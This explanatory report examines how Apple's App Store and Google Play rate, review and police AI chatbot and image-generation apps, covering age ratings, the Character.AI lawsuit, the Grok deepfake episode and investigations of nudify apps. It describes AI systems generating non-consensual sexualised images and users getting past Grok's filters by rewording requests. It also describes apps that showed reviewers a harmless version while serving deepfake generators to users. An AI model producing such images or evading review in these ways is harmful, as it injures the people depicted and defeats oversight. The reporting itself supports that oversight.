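The provider's own view of the risk can also strongly affect an app's rating. Claude and Gemini are both general assistants, but the App Store rates Claude 18+ and Gemini 13+. Anthropic declares infrequent profanity, mature themes, medical information, references to drugs and alcohol, sexual content and weapons. On the Canadian App Store's *Google Gemini* page, Google declares the same six, also as infrequent, and adds two kinds of violence and frightening themes. The declared content can't explain Claude's higher rating, so Anthropic almost certainly raised it to match its terms.

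Anthropic's age limit applies only to its own app. Common Sense Media notes that other companies license the Claude model and may build it into products for younger users. A teenager too young for the Claude app may therefore be using the same model in a homework app rated 9+.

Apple's policy also sets a minimum age of 13 for its own assistant, Siri AI. If another company made an equally capable assistant and declared only mild content, it could be rated 4+ or 9+ under Apple's questionnaire. Apple wouldn't require users to be at least 13 unless the company's own terms did.

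Providers that want teenage users also have a reason to report sensitive content as infrequent when they answer Apple's age-rating questions. OpenAI and Google both describe medical information in their apps as infrequent, which allows a 13+ rating. Answering "frequent" would raise the rating to 16+, and parental controls would then block many 13-to-15-year-olds whom OpenAI accepts. Neither company's answer is necessarily wrong, since Apple hasn't defined how much content counts as frequent.

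### Apple's higher-rating override

Apple lets developers replace the calculated rating with a higher one by choosing "Override to Higher Age Rating" at the end of the questionnaire. They can do this whenever they think the app should be rated higher. If the app's end-user licence agreement sets a minimum age above the calculated rating, Apple says the developer "must override to a rating that adheres to the requirements".

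This rule would keep every iPhone app's rating from falling below the minimum age in its own terms, but only if every developer followed it. Apple's instructions don't mention anyone checking the rating against the terms, and the questionnaire has no question about the minimum age. A company could easily miss a mismatch if its lawyers write the terms and its engineers fill in the questionnaire. A provider that later raises its minimum age also has to remember to update the rating.

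Apple's wording is also somewhat ambiguous, because it refers to a licence agreement, whereas chatbot companies tend to put their age limits in general terms of service that cover the website and the app. Apple presumably means to include both kinds of document.

Even a careful developer can't always make the two ages match:

- Apple has only five ratings. Talkie's provider bars children under 14 in some countries, and the lowest rating that respects this is 16+, which shuts out users of 14 and 15.
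- An override applies in every country where the app is on sale, with adjustments only for countries that have their own rating scales. Character.AI's terms would call for 13+ in the US and 16+ in France.
- No rating can express a condition such as Grok's "13 with a parent's consent". A parent who approves the download hasn't necessarily seen xAI's terms or agreed to them.
- The override only goes up. A provider whose app gets a higher rating than its terms require can change the app, change its answers or accept the loss of younger users.

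An override also makes the store page harder to understand, because Apple still displays the content descriptions from the original answers. The Canadian App Store's *Replika* page shows an 18+ rating but lists infrequent profanity and health topics, which would produce a 9+ rating under Apple's table. A parent reading it might wonder why the app is for adults. When the rating was 17+, Protect Young Eyes complained that the page didn't mention the sexual features sold in the app. Apple's new question about romantic companions should improve this if Replika's developer answers "yes", because the declared answers would then include the reason for the rating.

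Google Play bases its ratings on answers to questions about an app's content, and the results suggest that providers' age limits have little influence. Anthropic evidently raised Claude's rating on the App Store, but the app is still rated Teen on Google Play.

### What auditors have found

Concern about these mismatches predates the chatbots. In 2022 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Reviewing the Enforcement of App Age Ratings* examined how both stores treated children under 13 and teenagers from 13 to 17. The analysts created test accounts for an 11-year-old and a 13-year-old in each store and looked at popular apps. The Centre concluded that the age restrictions were easy to bypass and that the stores enforced ratings inconsistently. It also found that ratings differed between the two stores and from the apps' own terms of service. Apple has since replaced its rating scale and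 both companies have changed their controls for children, so the study describes earlier systems. But the table above shows that store ratings still differ from developers' terms.

Two American child-safety groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, worked with a researcher who reviewed as many App Store apps as possible in 24 hours. Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent* reports that they found more than 200 apps rated 4+, 9+ or 12+ with content or features they considered worrying for those ratings. These included AI girlfriend apps and AI tools that score a person's looks. The groups published their report in December 2024, before Apple changed its rating scale. They searched categories they already considered risky and used their own judgement of what suits a child, so the figure shows that such apps were easy to find but doesn't measure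 their share of the store.

The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reports how often store ratings were wrong, though for games. A year after Australia began requiring higher ratings for games with simulated gambling or loot boxes (paid items with random contents), researchers led by Marcus Carter found wrong ratings on 20 percent of the App Store's top 100 games and 48 percent of Google Play's. Those games are easier to rate than chatbots because a loot box is either in the game or not, the law specifies the rating, and an outsider can check. If the stores' systems fail this often on a yes-or-no question, there is little reason to trust them to judge whether sexual content in a chatbot is "infrequent". Deepsee.io's count of companion apps open to minors is further reason for doubt.

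Testing a chatbot directly gives better evidence about that one app. Grok has had an unusual amount of such testing, and its App Store rating has risen twice:

| When | App Store rating | What was known about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Before Apple's new scale took effect | 12+ | A journalist's tests drew sexual descriptions from its companion Ani |
| January 2026 | 13+ | The store page advertised romantic companions |
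| June 2026 | 16+ | xAI declared frequent mature or suggestive themes |

9to5Mac described the first of these tests, by the technology journalist Casey Newton, and judged the results inconsistent with a 12+ rating. The change from 12+ to 13+ probably reflects only Apple's conversion of old ratings to its new scale. At that point the American App Store's *Grok* page listed the companions Valentine, "a romantic male with poetic charm", and Ani, who "blushes and sends hearts as your bond grows". xAI declared infrequent profanity, mature themes and medical information, and no sexual content.

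Later that month, Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) tested the mobile app, the website and Grok's account on the social network X. It rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and criticised the age verification and content moderation. By June, xAI was declaring frequent mature themes and infrequent sexual content, according to an overseas edition of the App Store's *Grok* page. It's unclear whether outside criticism, Apple or xAI's own review led to the change.

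Grok's rating will have to rise again, to 18+, if the app still has romantic companions when xAI answers Apple's new question about them. Parental controls would then block every user between 13 and 17, whom xAI accepts with a parent's consent. xAI could remove the companions, raise its minimum age or let its terms conflict with the rating.

### Character.AI's rating and the Garcia case

Character.AI's App Store rating has changed more than Grok's. SplitMetrics' *Character AI*, a page from an app-marketing firm that tracks store listings, listed it as 12+ in September 2024. That record may have been out of date, since it gave the app's last update as four months old. Internet Matters later recorded 17+, the highest rating on Apple's old scale, and by May 2026 the app was rated 18+, the new maximum. Protect Young Eyes' *Character.AI* lists the 18+ rating alongside Google's Teen rating and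 rates the risk from sexual content and bad language as high.

Megan Garcia cited the early rating in a lawsuit against Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which she filed in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at the age of 14, after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Her case was mainly about the product's design and its lack of warnings and safeguards, but she also used the rating to argue that the company had presented the app as suitable for children.

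The rating was a year lower than the minimum age of 13 in the company's terms, but this difference can't have mattered to Setzer, who was 14. The app would still have been open to him if Apple had made ratings match terms exactly. To keep him out, either the company or Apple would have had to decide, in Apple's case from the content, that the chatbots weren't for 14-year-olds.

Character.AI expressed sorrow over the death, pointed to safety features it was adding and asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' messages to users. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider whether the 12+ rating had misled parents.

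## What a chatbot must do to pass store review

Besides having a correct age rating, a chatbot must meet Apple's and Google's rules on what an app may contain and which safeguards its developer must build. Apple spreads its rules for chatbots over several numbered guidelines, most of which it wrote for other kinds of app. Google has a short policy written for generative AI. Apple changed its guidelines in June 2026 and again on 16 October, as Mendes reported in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (2026).

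### Offensive and sexual content on the App Store

Apple's Guideline 1.1 bans content that is offensive, upsetting, in exceptionally poor taste, or "just plain creepy". Its examples include mean-spirited remarks about religion or race, encouragement of violence, and reckless use of weapons.

No chatbot could follow all of the stores' content rules exactly. Apple, for example, bans inaccurate quotations of religious texts, and language models sometimes misquote. It also bans false information, even in apps labeled "for entertainment purposes". Its examples of false information are fake location trackers and inaccurate device data, so it probably doesn't intend to reject every app whose model makes mistakes. In practice, a developer has to show that the chatbot isn't designed to produce banned content and usually refuses requests for it.

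Apple's guideline 1.1.4 bans explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities if their purpose is erotic. The word "descriptions" means the rule covers chatbots that produce only text. The hypothetical romantic companion introduced earlier can pass only if it avoids explicit content. Its developer therefore has to make the model follow a rule that depends partly on intention, even though many users will try to get the model to break it.

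Reviewers can apply Guideline 1.1 to apps that look fairly harmless. In *I would like advice on how to address Guideline 1.1*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes an AI app that builds a virtual model from the user's face photo and body information and dresses it in different outfits. Apple rejected the app, citing "simulating outfit try-ons and styling". The developer had told users to upload only their own photos and limited the app to the front-facing camera. This is only the developer's account. Software that changes the clothes on a real person's picture is technically close to software that removes them, which may explain the reviewer's caution.

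Apple is even stricter about what people see before they download an app. Icons, screenshots and previews must suit a 4+ rating whatever the app's own rating, so even a romantic companion app must use images suitable for young children in its store listing.

### Filtering, reporting and blocking

Apple wrote guideline 1.2 for apps in which users post things for other people to see. Developers must provide:

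- a way to filter objectionable material
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- the ability to block abusive users
- published contact details

A chatbot's filter has to check both the user's messages and the model's replies. The app can put a report button beside each reply. Blocking makes less sense when the other party is a machine, but the provider can still block a user who keeps trying to produce banned material. Apple sets no deadline for a "timely" response.

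Since October, developers of private chatbots have had a much weaker case for arguing that Apple's guideline 1.2 doesn't apply to them because nobody is posting anything. Apple says it clarified which content and types of app the guideline covers. Vránová (2026), in *Apple zpřísnil pravidla App Storu kvůli intimním deepfakům*, reports that it now covers apps for creating content with AI. The Chinese text of the guideline in IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) adds intimate images shared without consent to the opening list of problems, alongside intellectual property infringement and anonymous bullying.

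Developers must now "proactively prevent" such images, including AI-generated ones, as well as remove them. For an image generator, this means blocking them before they appear. A complaints process alone would do little, because the user usually requested the image, and the person shown may not have the app or know the image exists.

The June revision made developers responsible for removing content that breaks the guideline, their terms of service or their community standards, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple can therefore enforce a provider's own rules. If those rules forbid romantic role-play with minors and the chatbot engages in it, Apple can treat that as a violation even if the conversation wasn't explicit. When Apple finds violating content, it asks the developer to remove it and submit a plan for improvement.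 Since October, a developer who fails to build adequate safeguards also risks breaching Apple's Developer Code of Conduct.

Guideline 1.2 also allows Apple to remove, without notice, services that "end up being used primarily" for pornography, bullying or threats. Apple judges these services by how people use them, regardless of what the developer intended.

### Medical and dangerous advice

Guideline 1.4 allows Apple to reject an app whose behavior risks physical harm. Under 1.4.1, Apple may scrutinize medical apps more closely if they could give inaccurate information. They should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions. If an app claims to measure something, such as blood pressure, the developer must disclose the data and methods behind the claim. If Apple can't validate them, it will reject the app.

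These requirements only partly cover chatbots. One that claimed to measure a user's blood oxygen with the phone's camera would fail review. But the hypothetical general assistant described earlier takes no measurements. It tells someone that a rash looks like an allergy, and Apple doesn't ask how often it is right. If Apple considers it a medical app at all, guideline 1.4.1 may require only that it remind users to check with a doctor.

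Guideline 1.4.2 fits chatbots even less well. It requires drug dosage calculators to come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, insurer, pharmacy or other approved body, or to have approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. A general assistant can often work out a dose from a child's weight if a parent asks. Apple evidently means the rule for dedicated calculators, since a literal reading would keep most general assistants out of the store.

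A developer who reports frequent medical information must also make the medical device declaration described earlier. If a regulator has cleared the app, Apple asks for a link to the clearance documents. Healthcare apps should be submitted by the organisation that provides the service, so an individual developer with a therapy chatbot may have trouble passing review even if the chatbot is good.

Apple has no guideline specifically on self-harm. Under the closest one, 1.4.5, apps shouldn't urge people into activities that risk physical harm to themselves or others. Apple gives bets and challenges as examples. A chatbot that encouraged a user to stop eating would clearly break the rule, but one that continued a role-play after the user expressed suicidal thoughts might not.

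### Apps that offer many chatbots

Apple's guideline 4.7 covers software that an app offers but that isn't in the binary, the compiled file the developer submits. This includes chatbots, mini games, streaming games, plug-ins and game emulators. The developer is responsible for all of this software and must include filtering, reporting and blocking (4.7.1). The developer must also get the user's explicit consent each time the app shares data with any of this software (4.7.3), and provide an index with a link to every item (4.7.4).

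The index makes sense for an app with thousands of characters, but a homework helper with a single assistant would have only one entry to list. Apple doesn't explain whether a chatbot that makes up the whole app counts as software offered "in" the app. Most such chatbots run on a server, outside the binary, which favours counting them, while the rules about indexes and separate consents favour excluding them. Building the filter and the report button satisfies both readings, and guideline 1.2 probably requires them anyway.

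Apple clarified the wording of guideline 4.7.5 in November 2025. An app must let users identify software that exceeds the app's age rating, and must limit underage users' access to it by "verified or declared age". Guideline 1.2.1(a) sets the same rule for material made by an app's own community of creators. Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* also highlights 1.2.1(a) among the changes. An app where users design characters could fall under either guideline.

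An app rated 13+ may therefore contain chatbots unsuitable for 13-year-olds, as long as it labels them and asks for the user's age. A parent who sees only the rating is unlikely to expect this. Apple has narrowed the gap with a new rating question about sexual or romantic companions, since a single such companion raises the whole app's rating to 18+. But an app with a lower rating could perhaps still offer a character who specialises in gory horror stories behind an age gate.

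The age check can be weak because the rule allows a "declared age", so a 12-year-old can pass by typing in a false birth date. Talkie, which let users report their own age, would apparently have met this part of the rule.

Apple's guideline 5.1.4, on children's data, says apps may ask for a birth date only to comply with children's privacy laws and other applicable law, and must offer something useful or entertaining to people of any age. Read strictly, this conflicts with an adults-only chatbot that asks for a birth date and turns away everyone under 18, though Apple presumably doesn't read it that way.

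### Permission to send conversations to another company's model

Many chatbot providers use another company's model, so whatever the user types goes to that company. Apple's guideline 5.1.2(i) has expressly covered this since November 2025. Developers must clearly disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first, according to 9to5Mac's report on Apple's list of changes.

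If the romantic companion runs on another company's model, the messages it sends to that company will include users' names, their worries and the names of people they know. Nearly all of that is personal data, so the app should say where the messages go and wait for the user to agree before it sends the first one. A paragraph in the privacy policy wouldn't count as explicit permission. The app still needs a policy, in which the provider must confirm that the model company will protect the data equally well. Users also need an easy way to withdraw consent, although the companion can't reply without sending their messages to the model.

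A company that runs its own model has no third party to disclose, at least for the model itself. Apple doesn't say whether running a freely available model on rented servers counts as sharing data with "third-party AI".

This problem would be harder for the homework helper in the App Store's Kids category, where apps may not send personally identifiable information to third parties. Children will type their names and schools into a chatbot even when told not to. The developer would need to either run the model itself or reliably remove such details before they leave the app.

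An app that adds little to another company's model can also fail review for reasons unrelated to safety. Apple rejects repackaged websites under guideline 4.2, and since June it has told developers in its spam rule not to submit apps "indistinguishable from what's already widely available". Apple's examples include dating, flashlight and fortune-telling apps. Chatbots aren't on the list, but the general warning would fit one of many apps that pass questions to the same model. Developers also need approval to use another company's product name or logo in an app's name or icon, and this includes the name of the model the app uses.

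### Google Play's policy on AI-generated content

Google announced its AI-Generated Content policy in October 2023 and began applying it in early 2024. The main new requirement was that apps include a button for reporting offensive output. In June 2024 Google also advised developers to test their AI tools with different kinds of users and with prompts designed to draw out harmful content, and to keep records of the tests because Google might ask to see them.

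Google requires apps that generate content with AI to follow all its existing rules, and to prohibit and prevent the generation of restricted content. Users must be able to report offensive content to the developer without leaving the app. Google says developers "should" use the reports to improve their filters and moderation.

In a separate explanation, Google gives examples of content that breaks the policy:

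- sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented
- voice or video recordings of real people that facilitate scams
- content that encourages harmful behaviour, such as self-harm or dangerous activities
- deceptive or false election content
- material for bullying and harassment
- AI apps intended mainly for sexual gratification
- fake official documents
- malicious code

Deepfakes have become the most pressing concern. In August, the senior director of trust and safety for Google's app store singled out non-consensual intimate imagery as a new safety challenge that AI features bring (Aquino, 2026, *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*).

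Google's list names several dangers that Apple covers only in general terms, including self-harm, malicious code and election falsehoods. It is less precise about companion apps. It clearly bans an app designed for sexual role-play. A romantic companion app with some sensual conversation is arguably meant mainly to provide company, but its approval would depend on whether Google agreed.

Google's reporting requirement has the same weakness as Apple's, because it relies on users disliking what the chatbot wrote. A 14-year-old who is attached to a companion and enjoys its flirting has no reason to report it. And because reports go to the developer, Google doesn't automatically learn of them.

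Google exempts three kinds of app from the policy "at this time". The first only hosts AI-generated content, such as a social network with no AI tools of its own. The second only summarises documents or search results and has no other features. The third is a productivity app that uses AI to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts.

A small design change can end an exemption. A document summariser that lets the user ask follow-up questions does more than summarise, so it is probably a chatbot. The shopping assistants mentioned earlier are harder to classify. Google's example of a covered chatbot is one in which conversation is "a central feature of the app". That is hardly true of an app for ordering groceries, but none of the exemptions describes a shopping assistant either. Google's other rules apply either way.

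Apps where users share characters or chats must also meet Google's *User-generated content* rules, which require clear terms of use, in-app reporting and a way for users to block one another. These apps must hide incidental sexual content by default and keep it from minors.

| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Explicit sexual material, including text; intimate images of people who haven't consented; encouragement of violence or dangerous acts | Sexual deepfakes; apps mainly for sexual gratification; encouragement of self-harm; scams, malicious code and the other listed content |
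| What must be built in | Filtering, reporting, blocking and contact details; an age limit on chatbots that exceed the app's rating | Safeguards against restricted content; reporting without leaving the app |
| What must be tested | The app, for crashes and bugs | No set safety test; Google recommends testing the model and keeping records |
| What must be disclosed | To users, any sharing of personal data with third-party AI; to reviewers, every new feature | To users, the data the app collects and shares |

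### What a reviewer can see

An Apple reviewer can talk to the real chatbot using the finished app, a demo account and the developer's notes. If legal or security obligations prevent the developer from providing an account, Apple may approve a demo mode instead, but it must show everything the app can do.

A reviewer can find the report button, check whether the app asks permission before it sends data to another company's model, and type a few blunt sexual requests. These checks are enough to establish what kind of product the app is. An app built to produce pornography will usually do so when asked, unless its developer has hidden the feature.

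A reviewer who reads only a few dozen replies will probably miss rare failures. If a share *p* of a chatbot's replies is harmful, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one harmful reply in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 50 replies has about a 5 percent chance of seeing one. A million users who each send 30 messages a day would receive about 30,000 harmful replies daily. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 replies and find no harmful ones. The calculation treats replies as random draws, but a reviewer who knows where a model is weak will find harmful replies faster, while one who asks only about safe topics such as the weather may never find any.

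Reviewers also can't test how a chatbot behaves in long conversations. A demo account is normally new, so a companion chatbot with a memory has no history stored, and the reviewer sees only its first-day behaviour, though people may use it for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Sewell Setzer had been talking to Character.AI's chatbots for months before he died. A reviewer with an adult's demo account might also miss the version for teenagers, unless the developer supplied a second account.

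Finally, the chatbot can change after Apple has reviewed it. Guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading code that changes their features, but a provider can replace the model on its own server without the app downloading anything. The new guideline 2.5.19, on hidden features, covers functions that weren't in the version Apple reviewed. A provider whose new model can make images, when the old one couldn't, has added a function and should declare it. But if the new model only flirts more readily, it's unclear whether that counts as an added function, and Apple would have no obvious way of noticing the change.

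### How a safety evaluation differs

In a safety evaluation, testers decide in advance which behaviours would be dangerous and write hundreds or thousands of prompts that might produce them. They may simulate users of different ages and hold long conversations. They grade the replies, report how often the chatbot failed, and run the tests again when the model changes. Common Sense Media's work with teenage test accounts was a modest version of this. Evaluations also miss problems, because testers can't think of everything and a model may behave differently with real users. But unlike store review, which ends in the approval or rejection of an app, an evaluation measures how often a particular model fails.

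Neither Apple's guidelines nor Google's AI policy requires a developer to submit safety test results. Google's recommendation to keep records comes closest to such a requirement, and Apple can ask for evidence. Anyone who uses an app for health research on people must get approval from an independent ethics board and show proof on request. The developer of a companion chatbot for lonely people doesn't need this approval, and large AI companies that already have evaluation results don't have to show them to the reviewer.

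The stores don't require a crisis protocol, which is a set procedure for when a user mentions suicide, such as dropping the role-play and giving a helpline number. Google bans content that encourages self-harm, but a chatbot that changed the subject would comply. Apple requires apps to obey the law wherever they are on sale, so where the law requires a crisis protocol, an app must have one to stay in the App Store, at least under Apple's written rules.

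Neither company's AI rules limit emotional dependence. They don't cap the length of a session or stop a companion from pleading with a user who wants to log off. Apple's Developer Code of Conduct says that apps should never "prey on users" or engage in manipulative practices, and a reviewer could stretch this to cover a chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving, though the passage is mostly about money. Apple's rule 4.5.4 is more promising. It bars apps from sending promotional notifications unless the user has opted in, and an "I miss you" message from a companion whose owner sells subscriptions looks much like marketing.

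### Which Apple rules apply outside the App Store

Apple marks the guidelines that also apply to notarised apps, which are the apps it checks for distribution through alternative marketplaces. The marks applied to the EU in the November 2025 edition of the guidelines and also covered Japan by February 2026. The February marks divide the rules for chatbots as follows.

| Subject | App Store only | Outside the App Store as well |
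|---|---|---|
| Content | Ban on explicit sexual material (1.1.4) | Ban on false information and features (1.1.6) |
| Moderation | Filtering, reporting and blocking (1.2, 4.7.1) | Age limits on chatbots and creator content above the app's rating (4.7.5, 1.2.1(a)) |
| Health and danger | Ban on encouraging drug use, smoking or heavy drinking (1.4.3) | Medical accuracy, dosage calculators, dangerous activities (1.4.1, 1.4.2, 1.4.5) |
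| Data | Kids category limits (1.3) | Permission before sharing data with third-party AI (5.1.2(i)) |
| Honesty | | Truthful rating answers (2.3.6); no hidden features (then 2.3.1, now 2.5.19) |

Apple requires a pornographic companion app in a European marketplace to ask users' permission before sending their sexual fantasies to another company's model. The app's icon must still be suitable for a 4+ age rating. Apple doesn't require a filter or a report button, but the marketplace may set stricter rules.

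The opening paragraph of Guideline 4.7, which Apple marks as applying everywhere, requires the chatbots that developers offer to comply with "these Guidelines". Taken literally, this would bring back the ban on pornography for any app that falls under 4.7. Apple more likely means the guidelines for the developer's chosen route, since Apple itself says that pornography apps have reached iPhones this way.

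The new duty to prevent intimate images of people who haven't consented also seems to apply only in the App Store. Apple put it in guideline 1.2, whose main text was not marked in February as applying outside the store, and its October notice mentioned alternative distribution only when banning apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children. An app that digitally undresses children in photographs would fall under that ban on every distribution route Apple controls. For an app that does this to adults, the obstacle outside the App Store would be Apple's general requirement to obey local law, so the result would depend on the country.

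## Enforcing the rules after approval

A chatbot that passed store review can later break the rules if its provider changes the model or users find a way around the filters. Apple and Google then have to notice the problem and decide how hard to press the developer.

### The steps open to a store

Apple and Google have similar powers. The examples here all come from Apple, because more is known about how it has handled individual cases.

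| Step | What it means for the developer | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The store asks about a complaint or a news report | Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok in January |
| Demand for a plan | The developer must explain how it will improve moderation | Apple demanded one from both teams |
| Rejected update | The developer can't release its new version | Apple rejected Grok at least twice |
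| Removal | Nobody new can download the app | Apple removed Talkie in November |
| Closed account | The developer loses every app it has in the store | In July Apple began closing the accounts behind three nudify apps |

Apple doesn't have to take these steps in order. Its guidelines let it remove some kinds of app without notice, and in February 2026 it added random and anonymous chat apps to the list, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says ‘random or anonymous chat’ apps no longer welcome*.

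Steps milder than removal have little direct effect on a chatbot. If Apple rejects an update, the previous version stays in the store and keeps using the same server, so a harmful feature that runs on the server still works. The rejection puts pressure on the provider because it can't ship new features or fix bugs, and because Apple may remove the app next.

Removing an app from a store, as happened with Talkie, stops only new downloads. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found that nudify apps also kept working on test phones after their removal.

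### Grok and the images of January 2026

Grok is both a separate app and a feature of X, Musk's social network, so the stores had to deal with two apps. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes how X users were asking Grok at the start of 2026 to alter photos of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children, and users shared the results on X.

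According to EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, people used Grok to make an estimated 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. The numbers appear to come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images. Senator Ossoff (2026) cites the group's report in a letter to Apple. The estimate depends heavily on what the researchers counted as sexualised, and many of the images showed swimwear rather than nudity. The figure for children is less certain than the total because it rests on less than one percent of the images.

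Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google in January, urging them to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. According to Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators argued that both companies had moved quickly against apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. They added that ignoring Grok would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads.

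Apple said almost nothing publicly. On 30 January it answered the senators in a letter, which NBC News obtained and reported in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* describe what it contained:

1. After complaints and news coverage, Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok. It found that both apps broke its guidelines and demanded a plan for better moderation.
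2. Musk's company submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. The company submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations", but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After further changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

All this took about a month at most, since the letter of 30 January already mentions the approval.

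In January xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to photos of real people and blocked image generation in some places. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* says Apple instigated these changes, which probably gives Apple too much credit. The European Commission, California's attorney general and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Apple's two rejections must have added to the pressure, but the public record doesn't show how much they contributed to the changes.

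Much less is known about Google, which kept both apps on Google Play. As of April, it hadn't published any reply to the senators, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. No warning to xAI or rejected update has been made public.

### Whether the changes to Grok worked

They worked in part. According to 9to5Mac, NBC News found in April that the number of images had fallen considerably since January, but it had still documented dozens of cases in the previous month in which Grok sexualised people without their consent. Some users had reworded their requests to ask for towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. X responded that it strictly prohibits such images and monitors attempts to evade its safeguards.

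Around the same time, testers for Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* uploaded photos to Grok's iPhone and Android apps and asked Grok to undress the women in them, but it refused. The two results are compatible, because it is easier to filter out requests for nudity than every request for a revealing outfit. NBC also seems to have looked mainly at images posted on X, the app that Apple had cleared first.

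The testers also found a problem that Apple couldn't have solved through Grok's own app. An iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, which told users that xAI might process their uploads, made a topless picture of a clothed woman on request. Its developer said they had "no idea" that Grok could produce such content, then tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app and raised its rating from 16+ to 18+. Apple had spent January pressing xAI to fix Grok's app, but xAI's model was still undressing people in this one. Stores enforce their rules app by app, so fixing one app doesn't necessarily fix the others that use the same model, and a developer can supply its model to any number of apps.

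### The nudify investigations

Grok got most of the attention, but many smaller apps could do the same thing or worse. The Tech Transparency Project published its first study of them on 27 January 2026. Its testers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", and added apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. Using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist, they tried to get each app to undress the woman or put her face on a nude body with only its free features. Some apps had no free features, but their home screens showed templates for undressing people.

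They found 47 such apps on the App Store and 55 on Google Play, with 38 on both, for a total of 64 different apps. One of them, DreamFace, which Apple rated for ages 9 and up, turned a photo of a woman in a sweater into a video of her dancing topless.

The group counted any app that could put a woman in a bikini, a fairly low threshold that some developers object to. In the group's April study, a companion chatbot called Kindroid refused to send a topless picture of a character based on an uploaded photo, but sent one in a bikini. The testers considered the picture a breach of Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. Kindroid's maker replied that swimwear isn't sexual content "under any standard definition". Google may use a different threshold. A lawyer for Reface, a face-swapping app with bikini templates, said Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant.

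The April study tested whether the stores' own search tools lead people to nudify apps. Using new accounts, the testers entered seven search terms in each store and tried the first ten results. Of the apps that came up, 18 of 46 on the App Store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could undress women or show them scantily clad. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app, and Apple sells all the advertising in its store. Apple's search box also suggested terms that led to nine nudify apps, and Google's suggestions led to two. Talkie, one of the apps advertised on Google Play, would not undress a woman in a photo but would put her in a red bikini.

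These studies searched for apps that broke the rules, so they can't show how common the problem is. A working paper from Cornell and Georgetown comes closer to measuring this. The researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nude images of people without their consent, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all.

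In October, the Tech Transparency Project tested both stores with accounts for a fictional 13-year-old and found 135 sexualized image apps. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that, with parental controls on, the Apple account could still download 24 of them and the Google account 51, and that neither store asked for a parent's approval. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the total again includes apps that only add bikinis or lingerie.

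### Apps that show reviewers something else

The apps in those studies mostly complied openly with the testers' requests. In early November, WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that concealed explicit deepfake generators. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the findings. The apps posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. After installation, each app contacted its developer's server, which controlled whether the user saw the harmless version or the deepfake generator. The operators ran explicit advertisements for the apps on Meta's platforms. WIRED traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

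Apple told WIRED that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later replaced the approved web content with pornography. Whichever account of the trick is right, a reviewer could have examined the app carefully and seen nothing wrong.

Honest chatbot providers also depend on servers, and they have good reasons to show different versions to different people, such as a stricter one for teenagers. Apple can't ban the technique without banning most chatbots, so it can only look for people who abuse it.

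### How many apps the stores removed

Apple and Google acted quickly once somebody gave them a list. The table compares what each investigation found with the removals that followed.

| Investigation in 2026 | Found on the App Store | Apple removed | Found on Google Play | Google removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | 47 | 28 | 55 | 31 |
| Tech Transparency Project, April | 18 | 15 | 20 | 7 |
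| San Francisco city attorney, July | 8 | 3 | 5 | Not disclosed |
| WIRED, November | Part of a network of 400 apps and domains | 19 | Part of the same network | Not disclosed |

The first figure for Apple comes from the company itself, while the Tech Transparency Project counted 27. The April removals may include apps that the testers found through search suggestions, so 15 out of 18 isn't a reliable success rate. The November figure comes from AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

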